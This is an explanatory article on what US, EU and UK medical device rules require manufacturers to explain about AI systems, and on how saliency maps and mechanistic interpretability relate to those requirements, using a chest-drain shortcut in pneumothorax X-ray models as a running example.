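# Explainability requirements for medical AI and what saliency maps and mechanistic interpretability deliver

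## What it means to explain a medical AI system

Medical device software is software that a manufacturer offers for a medical purpose, such as detecting a disease or calculating a dose. Some runs inside a machine, such as an insulin pump, and some stands alone and only analyses data. Regulators decide whether a program is a medical device by its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients the manufacturer offers it for. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the European rules, the decision depends almost entirely on what the company claims the software does, rather than on how it works.

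Much of the harm such software can do to patients is indirect. The law firm DLA Piper (2024), summarising a draft by an international forum of device regulators, said that harm commonly occurs when the program gives a user wrong information and the user then takes the wrong action. Many demands for explanation rest on the hope that the user could catch the error if they knew where the output came from.

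In medicine, artificial intelligence has been applied mainly to images. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list, 1,230 of them in radiology. Many such programs are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple arithmetic units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and a network can have millions of them. Developers give the network labelled examples, such as X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels. The result may be accurate, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, and its developers cannot simply find the reason for an output by inspecting the weights.

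### Who asks for an explanation

The regulator asks for an explanation before sale, when it decides whether to allow the device on the market, and after sale, when it monitors the device for failures. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

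Much of the software at issue is clinical decision support, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The clinician asks for an explanation at the point of care, with one patient waiting. The developer asks earlier, while building the model, to find faults before anyone tests it on patients. The patient may ask before consenting to a procedure that involves the software.

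One format of explanation will not suit developers, doctors and patients alike. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that a developer can work with complicated methods and displays that would not suit a doctor or patient without technical training.

### Three questions under one name

In FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American, Canadian and British regulators define transparency as clearly communicating relevant information about a device, including its intended use, development and performance. Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns how well someone can state the reasons for an output in a way the audience understands. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and they use "explanation" for answers to at least three questions.

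Explaining a medical AI system includes saying what it is for and how well it works. A manufacturer can do this with a statement of intended use and test results, without examining the model's internal workings. But the evidence can be thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

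People also want to know why the system gave a particular output for a particular patient. The answer identifies the parts of that patient's data that influenced the output, and it may be quite different for another patient.

An explanation can also describe how the model computes its outputs in general, that is, what information it extracts from an image and by what steps it turns that information into a diagnosis. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) make a similar distinction in *Unboxing the Black Box*, connecting "explainability" with the question "why?" and "interpretability" with "how?", though they add that the field has no universally accepted definitions.

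A local explanation covers a single output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Amann and colleagues illustrate the difference with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions produce a test result, so they have a global explanation, but they cannot explain the result of any individual test. For an AI system, they may be able to get both. Some global explanations, such as a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients, do not show what the model does with those inputs. Studying a model's internals can also produce a local explanation, for example when a researcher traces the computation behind one output.

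Explanations also differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately they describe what the model did, and in plausibility, which is how convincing they look to a person. Suppose a program explains a diagnosis of pneumonia by highlighting a cloudy patch in the lung. A radiologist will find that plausible, because they would look there too. If the model actually relied on a letter printed in the corner of the film, the explanation is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more misleading. A faithful explanation would highlight the letter, even though that would seem absurd to the radiologist. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to be more accurate when they come from a model simple enough to read directly, such as a logistic regression, than when a separate method approximates the workings of a neural network, though they think the approximations probably still have some value.

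### Saliency maps and mechanistic interpretability

A saliency map is an overlay on a medical image, often in bright colours, meant to mark the regions that influenced the model's output. An attribution method calculates the map by assigning each pixel a share of the responsibility for the output. On a chest X-ray with a positive result, the reader might see a red patch over the top of the left lung. This local explanation gives only a location. The reader has to work out what mattered there, which could be the lung itself or a wire that crosses it. Researchers also have to test the map's faithfulness, meaning whether the marked regions did influence the output.

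Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained model's weights and internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an image, to find what the model represents and how it produces its outputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka liken the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Researchers look for features, which are directions in the activations that respond to a recognisable property, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. A simpler tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. A successful probe does not show that the model uses that information.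 To test this, researchers have to intervene, for instance by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

### Shortcuts and automation bias

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the patient's position in COVID-19 scans. Amann and colleagues describe a model at Mount Sinai hospital in New York that appeared to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive-care patients, and its performance collapsed outside that hospital. Testing it on more images from Mount Sinai would not have exposed the fault, because the machine still predicted risk there.

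Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm or to look less carefully at an image the system has passed as normal. The second error is harder to notice because no action follows it. When a model relies on a shortcut, it makes systematic errors, and automation bias makes the clinician less likely to correct them.

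### A model that responds to the chest drain

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal, and *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* notes that the American College of Radiology counts it among the findings that clinicians should hear about within minutes. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so its presence usually means that someone has already made the diagnosis.

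Suppose developers train a model on a hospital's archive in which most X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" come from patients who already have a chest drain. The drain is easy to see, while the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be a faint line. Training favours any cue that fits the labels, and the presence of a drain fits them well.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this pattern in a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no drain. The radiologist then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain, and 80% did. The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives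 a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk, and the overall figure did not show this because most of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had been treated.

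A gap in accuracy is only indirect evidence of what the model responds to, since patients with drains may differ from the others in ways that also make their X-rays easier to classify. But *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also reports this pattern in CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, which performed poorly on pneumothorax without tubes and improved notably as the share of cases with tubes rose.

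*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same shortcut inside a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical text. The team attached 17 probes at successive depths of the model's image network. The final probe reached an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. The team interpreted a late rise in the probes' confidence as a sign of the shortcut, but the evidence is weak. In patients with pneumothorax, confidence rose whether or not there was a drain, and three of the five images the team inspected by eye contained a drain despite being labelled "no drain".

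Each of the four parties would want to know something different about such a model, and a full answer for one could be useless to another.

The regulator would want to know how often the device misses a pneumothorax in patients who have no drain, because an emergency tool is meant for them. After sale, it would want to know whether performance drops in hospitals where fewer patients have drains. Separate test results for patients with and without drains would answer both questions, without a saliency map or circuit. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could wrongly approve such a model on its overall results. But someone has to think of drains before they can split the results that way, so the team also tried an automatic method. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal activations, without using any information about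 drains. Drains were present in 17% of cases in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few. The same method found no useful groups in a set of bone X-rays. Examining a model's activations can therefore sometimes suggest which patients to test separately, but the regulator still needs the results of those tests.

A clinician reading a single X-ray wants to know whether to believe the model's output. If the model reports a pneumothorax and the saliency map highlights the chest drain, this warns the clinician that the model may be relying on the drain, but the warning isn't urgent because the patient is already being treated. The dangerous case is an untreated pneumothorax that the model labels as normal. The X-ray has no drain for the map to highlight, and automation bias may discourage a second look. A local explanation of this output would do little for the clinician. It would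 be more useful to know beforehand that the model performs poorly on untreated cases.

The developer wants to know whether the model depends on the chest tube and how to remove that dependence. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), Graf, Sitek and colleagues at IBM describe a system that identifies chest tubes as well as pneumothorax, and they report comparable performance with and without tubes. The problem persists, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes new experiments on drains with two public datasets. One dataset had no drain labels, so the researchers trained a separate classifier to supply them and discarded the images on which it was uncertain. After retraining a model, the developer also needs to find out whether the dependence has disappeared or moved to some other trace of treatment. This question is about how the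 model computes its outputs in general, and questions of this kind are the most obvious use for mechanistic methods.

The patient wants to know whether software helped read the X-ray, how likely it is to miss an illness like theirs, and whether a doctor also looked. Amann and colleagues compare this to consenting to an MRI scan, where a patient needs to understand the core principles and the risks but not every detail. They argue that a physician should at least be able to say what the system takes in and puts out, and that it learned from examples. If the patient has sudden chest pain and no chest drain, the most important thing to add is that most of the system's examples of collapsed lung came from people doctors had already treated.

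## What United States device rules ask manufacturers to explain

In the United States, explanation helps determine whether decision support software counts as a medical device. If it does, the manufacturer must describe the software to FDA, and the reasons for its outputs are a small part of that description. The demand for explanation is firmer at the first stage, but software that reads medical images still counts as a device even if it meets that demand.

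### Four criteria for staying outside the device rules

The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including clinical decision support that meets four criteria. Manufacturers of that software don't have to take it through FDA's device review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA regulates only some health care AI applications as devices.

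To stay outside the definition, a manufacturer must meet all four criteria. It must:

1. not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor;
2. intend it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
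3. intend it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. intend it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document it reissued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. The criteria are law, but the guidance is not binding. When FDA writes that a manufacturer "should" do something, it is recommending it, and the manufacturer may meet the criterion in another way.

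The criteria on images and on medical information classify software by its input data. FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result or a radiologist's written report as medical information, but the X-ray described in the report is an image. The stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor, and a genetic sequence are all patterns.

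Under the criterion on recommendations, software may offer a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one, but it may not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. Software that gives a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not meet the criterion. In January 2026, FDA softened this by saying that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy, FDA will not enforce the requirements for a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but it will regulate a program that examines the X-ray itself to produce the findings. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers, rather than to professionals, is also a device.

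### What a clinician must be able to review

The criterion on independent review is the one that concerns explanation. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling first state its purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it lists the values that set it off. FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which it argues grows when a decision is urgent. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 engineering conference paper, though researchers have since tested over-reliance in experiments with clinicians.

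FDA staff explained at an industry briefing in March 2026, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the agency now considers urgency only under the independent-review criterion, and no longer under the criterion on recommendations as well. Their example was software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to regulate this software if it predicts longer-term risk, but will oversee it as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

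FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell clinicians which inputs the software requires and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality the data must have.

The manufacturer should also explain in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The explanation should summarise the general approach, such as an analysis of published trials, an expert panel or a machine learning model. It should describe the data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the patients resemble their own and whether the developers kept development and test data separate. It should also report clinical study results, so that clinicians can see where the software may perform badly, for example in patient groups it has not been tested on.

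The remaining recommendations concern the individual patient. The output should include relevant information about that patient and make clear what is known and unknown, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. FDA adds that it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. For example, the software might show which of the patient's data matched which criteria in a practice guideline, or how the patient compares with a reference database.

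Only these patient-specific items address why the software gave a particular output. The rest describe what it is for, what it was built from and how well it works. FDA wants manufacturers to describe the basis for the output even if the software is complex or proprietary. But the description of the method can be general if that is enough for the intended user, and FDA does not ask for an analysis of a model's internal computation.

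One of FDA's examples of how the recommendations apply is a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure, using the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record. Another is a program that suggests what to do after an annual mammogram, using the patient's record and the latest mammogram report. Both give a clinician a list of options for a non-urgent decision, but FDA accepts only the kidney-failure program as meeting the criterion.

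| Information for the clinician | Kidney-failure treatment list | Mammogram follow-up list |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Clear | Clear |
| Inputs | Clear, with requirements for data quality | Too little detail on what the software takes from the record or the report |
| Development and validation | Plain-language description, naming the practice guidelines the software applies | Training on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and a summary of performance, but no details on the separation of training and test data, breast density or ethnicity |
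| Basis for this patient's list | How the patient's data match the guideline criteria, and which expected inputs are missing | Nothing on the key variables that influenced the list |
| Status | Not a device | Device |

The kidney-failure program is easy to review because it applies a guideline that exists outside the software. A nephrologist can check each match between the guideline and the patient's results without trusting the program. The mammogram program learned from 100,000 cases, so a clinician has no such guideline to consult and cannot tell from the number of cases why this patient's list includes an extra scan.

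FDA's other examples also suggest that "basis" mostly means medical evidence. A program that ranks cancer drugs passes when it gives the clinician the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments fails because it provides neither. FDA does not ask in either case how the software gets from the patient's record to the list.

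The objection about "key variables" in the mammogram example is the closest FDA comes to asking for an attribution method. Such a method could rank the entries in a patient's record by their influence on the output, so that a clinician could judge whether that influence is justified. But FDA sets no standard for how faithful the ranking must be to the model. If the ranking were inaccurate, the clinician would be reviewing factors the software had not used.

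### An X-ray classifier is a device however well it is explained

The pneumothorax model from the previous section takes in an X-ray, so it fails the criterion on images. Software has to meet all four criteria, so the product would still be a device however well the manufacturer explained it, even with a faithful saliency map, published training data and every circuit in the network traced. FDA specifically lists as devices software that detects and highlights abnormalities in an image and software that offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses based on an image. A ranked list would be acceptable if the software had worked from a written report instead.

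FDA therefore uses independent review to decide whether it regulates the software, not whether an imaging device is good enough to sell. The test does not bar an imaging device from the market if nobody can follow its reasoning, so the guidance is poor evidence that American regulators require imaging AI to be explainable.

These rules give some manufacturers a much stronger reason than others to explain their products. A company whose software works from patient records can avoid device regulation by explaining it well, but a company whose software reads X-rays cannot. FDA does not examine the test results of software that avoids regulation, so clinicians have to do some of the checking that a regulator would otherwise do. That is reasonable for a list of treatments drawn from a published guideline, but harder when the recommendation comes from a model trained on thousands of records.

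### What FDA proposes to ask about AI devices

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (7 January 2025) is the most detailed American text for software that counts as a medical device. It covers what a manufacturer should put in a marketing submission, the file it sends FDA to get permission to sell a device, and how it should manage the device afterwards.

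FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* put the final version on the agency's "B-list" of documents it intends to publish as resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 FDA moved it up to its top priorities for the coming fiscal year. It was still a draft then, and FDA was taking comments on its list of priorities until 30 November. Manufacturers can use the draft to see what the agency is thinking, but each page is marked "Not for Implementation".

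In the draft, FDA defines transparency as clearly communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design to the appropriate people, in a form they can understand and act on. The transparency principles that FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in June 2024 also cover the reasons for an output, which the draft's definition does not mention. The agencies use "logic" to mean information about how a device reached an output, or the basis for a decision, and they define explainability as how well someone can explain that logic to a person.

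The regulators call it valuable to share a model's logic, but only "when this information is available and easily understood", because it helps people assess an output critically when deciding on a patient's care. A neural network's logic may be unavailable or hard to understand. The principles still call for other communication from the manufacturer, such as describing known biases, failure modes and groups of patients missing from the data. A manufacturer can therefore follow all the principles, which are only guidance, without explaining any of the model's outputs.

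Some of the principles could help a clinician more than an explanation would. The regulators suggest showing a targeted warning when certain features appear in the input or output. For example, whenever the pneumothorax model labels an X-ray as normal, its manufacturer could warn clinicians that the model misses more cases in patients without a chest drain. The warning would appear when a saliency map has nothing to highlight.

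#### The device description and the model description

The draft guidance separates a description of the device from a description of the model. In the device description, the manufacturer states that the device uses AI and describes its inputs and outputs, who uses it and how it fits into clinical work. This part covers heatmaps, a common form of saliency map, which FDA lists with overlays and quality indicators as examples of displays that a user can turn on or off. The manufacturer should explain who controls these settings and how they might affect users' decisions. The labelling should also explain any visualisation that adds context to the output. FDA thus treats a heatmap as an optional part of the user interface.

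The model description is more technical. It covers the model's architecture, inputs, outputs, parameters and "features". Here "features" probably means the input variables that developers chose, rather than directions in a network's activations. The manufacturer should also explain how it trained the model and set any thresholds. FDA wants enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model".

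That standard is demanding, but it covers how to build the model rather than what the model has learned. A practitioner could follow the instructions exactly, train a network on the same hospital archive and get a second model that relies on chest drains, without discovering that either model does. A mechanistic study might reveal this reliance, but FDA does not list one among the contents of the model description.

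#### Shortcuts and test data

In its section on validation, FDA warns that a model can learn shortcuts, which it calls "spurious learnings", especially when data from different groups of patients come from different sites. If one demographic group had the disease more often in the training data, the model may use signs of membership in that group to predict the disease. FDA notes that such errors are especially hard to find in complex models, where the variables that matter "may not be understandable to humans".

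FDA concludes that the evaluation depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data, and does not recommend looking inside the model here. It recommends testing the model on data from different sites than those used to develop it, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends breaking down results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site, equipment and other relevant confounding factors.

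This would catch many shortcuts, such as the Mount Sinai model's reliance on a particular X-ray machine. It is less certain to catch a reliance on chest drains. Drains are common in every large hospital, so a test at three new sites could reproduce the problem unless the manufacturer accounted for drains as a confounding factor. FDA's list allows for this but does not explicitly mention treatment.

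Explanations could also affect performance by influencing the people who use the device. For imaging devices that assist a clinician, FDA says in the draft that the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. If the interface includes a heatmap, any help or harm it does will affect the result. But comparing the whole device with no device cannot separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's. That would require a third arm in which clinicians see the prediction alone.

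#### Explanation tools can mislead

The draft addresses explanation tools most directly in a short paragraph of its appendix on transparency. FDA says that these tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but that they "could also significantly mislead users" if they are not well designed and validated for the people who will use them. It therefore says manufacturers should develop and validate them "through appropriate testing".

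The paragraph does not explain which tests are appropriate. A manufacturer could test faithfulness by altering the part of an image that a heatmap highlights and checking whether the output changes. It could also test users by showing them outputs with and without the heatmap and measuring whether they make better decisions. FDA's phrase about validation for the target user group suggests testing users. But a heatmap could help users on the cases in a study and still be unfaithful, for instance if it always highlights the lung while the model responds to something else present in most of those cases. The fault might only emerge later, in patients for whom relying on the lung and relying on the other feature would give different outputs.

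Greater user confidence in a device does not clearly benefit patients. FDA says that suitable transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, and that research has shown that model cards, described below, increase users' trust and understanding. It names no study for either claim. Greater willingness to use a device helps patients when its output is right but may harm them when it is wrong, so a manufacturer would also need to show that users can still recognise errors.

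In another appendix, on usability, FDA accepts that users may not be able to completely understand the basis of a deep neural network's recommendation, even with comprehensive information about its inputs, nodes and weights, whereas they can follow a simple decision tree. They may then be unable to verify the network's output independently. FDA adds that the difficulty grows when users have little training in interpreting model outputs or must act urgently, and when the model has no evident biological mechanism or changes through updates.

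Decision support software that works from patient records would count as a device if users could not review the basis for its recommendations. For software that is already a device, FDA treats an unreviewable basis as a risk to manage. Manufacturers may need to show that users can find important information, understand it and apply it in real clinical decisions, perhaps through a feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. On that view, a manufacturer could not excuse poor performance on untreated pneumothorax just by disclosing it in the manual.

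#### The model card

A model card is a short, structured summary of a model. FDA suggests, but does not require, that manufacturers include one in the labelling and in the public summary of their submission. The suggested contents include the intended use, the model's architecture and accuracy, known biases and failure modes, gaps in the data, and plans for monitoring.

The FDA provides a completed example for an imaginary product that screens adults for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart muscle. The software uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model often applied to images and signals, to analyse ten seconds of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It reports that the disease is present, that it is unlikely, or that the recording is too poor to use. The manufacturer trained the model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested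 it on 25,000 from five health systems.

The model detected 84% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 83% of those without it. The example summary applies these figures to a population in which one person in five has the disease. Among 1,000 people, the software would detect 168 of the 200 with the disease and wrongly flag 136 of the 800 without it. A positive result would therefore be correct about 55% of the time (168 of 304).

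The example also breaks down the results by race, age, hospital and model of ECG machine. The share of cases detected was lowest in American Indian and Alaska Native patients (81.6%). Among the age groups, it was lowest in people over 79 (82.1%). According to the card, the model's performance is less certain in people under 40 because they made up only a tenth of the patients, and the study excluded anyone with a pacemaker.

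A clinician could act on this information. Someone who knows that nearly half of positive results are false will order an ultrasound scan before telling a patient that they have heart disease. But neither the card nor the accompanying summary identifies which part of the ECG influences the output, for one patient or in general. The only information they give about the model's inner workings is the type of network. FDA wrote the example to illustrate good communication about an AI device, and evidently considered it adequate without an explanation of any output.

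The agency may ask for different evidence for devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content and can answer the same request in many ways. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and invited comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to HospiMedica's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Regulating Generative AI Medical Devices*, the proposed evaluation draws on how physicians are trained. Manufacturers would first test a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical conditions before exposing patients to it.

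## What European and British rules ask manufacturers to explain

European law does not let a company keep decision support software out of device law by explaining it well, as US law sometimes does. The European Union's main law on medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), defines a device by its intended use. The kidney-failure program that FDA leaves unregulated would therefore probably be a device in Europe, even though a doctor could easily check its list against the guideline.

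The MDR does not require an explainable model. The AI Act of 2024 includes duties about interpreting outputs, but they will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and legislators may stop the Act from applying directly to devices before then.

### Duties under the Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the MDR contains the general safety and performance requirements. A device must be safe and effective and perform as its manufacturer intended. The manufacturer must also minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and any that remain must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. A manufacturer can meet both requirements with test results and a risk analysis, without knowing how the model reaches its outputs.

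Some other requirements in the annex relate to explanation indirectly. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of users' knowledge, training and working conditions. An explanation display could help reduce that risk, but a clearer warning or better training might work as well. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the performance and any remaining risks. If the manufacturer of the pneumothorax model knew that the model missed more cases in patients without a chest drain, it would have to tell the hospital in these instructions.

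The preamble (reproduced in an unofficial copy by the Johner Institut) calls for transparency and information "appropriately presented for the intended user", so that patients and professionals can make informed decisions. This resembles FDA's idea of transparency, and a manufacturer can satisfy either without explaining individual outputs.

The MDR sorts devices into classes by risk. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, with the highest class, III, for life-threatening decisions (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*). From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the device before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell it. The notified body's involvement also determines whether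 the AI Act's stricter rules apply.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act classifies a medical device as "high-risk" if AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. The Act places most duties on the provider, usually the manufacturer, which must give certain information and controls to the deployer, such as a hospital.

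The stated reason for these duties is that some AI systems are opaque and complex. According to *Recital 72*, the relevant part of the preamble as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties, and the binding articles require less.

#### Article 13: interpreting the output

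Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Manufacturers meet this requirement mainly through the instructions for use, which must include the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people.

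"Interpret" could mean knowing what an output means, for instance that a score of 0.8 is above the threshold for an alert but is not an 80% chance of disease. That requires a few sentences in the manual. It could also mean knowing why the model gave a particular patient a score of 0.8, which might require an attribution method or a simpler model.

The list of required contents gives some support to both readings. The instructions must, "where applicable", describe the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" and include information that helps deployers interpret the output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explainability techniques as a direct way of supplying both kinds of information. However, the text reads more naturally as requiring a manufacturer to describe an explanation tool if the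 product has one than as requiring it to add one. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the application of Article 13 among the Act's open questions and attributes much of the difficulty to the range of technologies and uses the Act covers.

On the narrower reading, the pneumothorax model could comply without a saliency map. The manufacturer would explain the score and the alert threshold in the instructions, and give separate results for patients with and without drains. It could hardly call this weakness unforeseeable, because researchers have published on it since 2019.

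Article 13 requires the information in the instructions to be "correct", but it names no technical method and sets no test of faithfulness. If a manufacturer wrote that a heatmap shows why the model reached its result, and the map was unfaithful, the instructions would arguably break the correctness requirement. A more cautious description would avoid the problem but give the clinician less reason to look at the map.

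#### Article 14: overseeing the system

Article 14 concerns the people a hospital assigns to oversee the system. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override an output, or stop the system.

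The provider can build measures into the product or identify measures for the hospital to carry out. A warning that an X-ray is too poor to analyse would help with anomalies in a single image. But a radiologist reading one X-ray at a time could not easily notice that the model misses untreated pneumothorax, because each error looks like an ordinary negative result. A monthly comparison of the model's outputs with the radiologists' final reports, split by whether the patient had a drain, would be more likely to reveal the pattern. Article 14 allows this comparison but does not require it.

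Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias. A training session or an on-screen notice might satisfy that requirement, even if clinicians kept accepting wrong outputs as often as before. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead of requiring awareness of it. The manufacturer could measure the risk in a reader study that included deliberately wrong outputs, but the article does not require one.

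Overseers should interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest any of these provisions comes to naming a technique. A saliency map could be such a tool, and so could a calibration chart, which shows how often patients with a given score have the disease. The words "for example" and "available" make it hard to read the phrase as a duty to supply either.

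#### Annex IV: the technical file

Notified bodies and authorities receive more detail than hospitals do. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design decisions, the objective that the system optimises and "the relevance of the different parameters".

In the last phrase, "parameters" more plausibly refers to choices such as the input variables and alert thresholds than to the neural network's weights, because the phrase appears among the design specifications. If it meant the weights, the provider would have to state the relevance of millions of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. If it refers to design choices, a provider could describe the general logic by saying that a convolutional network converts an X-ray into a score, that training adjusted it to match radiologists' labels, and that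 scores above a threshold trigger an alert. This description would be accurate whether or not the model relies on chest drains.

Annex IV also requires providers to assess the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. A provider that offers a heatmap could include its tests of the map in this assessment, and one that doesn't could explain why the score and instructions are enough. The file must also cover accuracy for particular groups and foreseeable sources of risk, so a notified body again has grounds to ask about drains. A manufacturer could add a circuit analysis, but the annex doesn't require one.

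Technical standards could eventually be more specific about methods. The annex requires providers to list the harmonised European standards they applied or, if they applied none, to describe their own solutions in detail. Legislators cited delays to those standards as one reason for changing the timetable, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

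### Which patients can demand an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 give patients no direct rights. Article 86 of the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses of AI such as assessing applications for public benefits. Most medical devices are high-risk because of device law instead, so the right does not cover decisions based on them.

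Annex III covers a varied set of medical uses. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Essential Services* and from non-binding draft guidelines that the law firm Osborne Clarke summarises in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

| Use of AI | In Annex III? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department | Yes | Emergency triage |
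| Assigning urgency to emergency calls | Yes | Emergency calls |
| Deciding who is eligible for a public screening programme | Yes | Access to public services |
| Setting health insurance premiums | Yes | Insurance risk and pricing |
| Sorting patients into early or advanced disease by their gait | Yes, in the draft | Biometric categorisation |
| Checking health insurance claims | No | None |
| Estimating healing time to manage beds | No | None |
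| Diagnosing a disease from an X-ray | No | None |

A triage tool can also be a medical device, and then both sets of rules apply and the patient keeps the right to an explanation. The pneumothorax model falls outside Annex III if it only reports a finding to a radiologist. If the hospital also used it to move patients up the emergency queue, the manufacturer would have to consider whether it had become a triage system. Osborne Clarke notes that the draft counts heart recordings as biometric data, so tools that use an electrocardiogram to group patients by disease stage could also be in scope. A patient could then have a right to an explanation after an AI analysis of their heartbeat but not after one of their chest X-ray, for no obvious medical reason.

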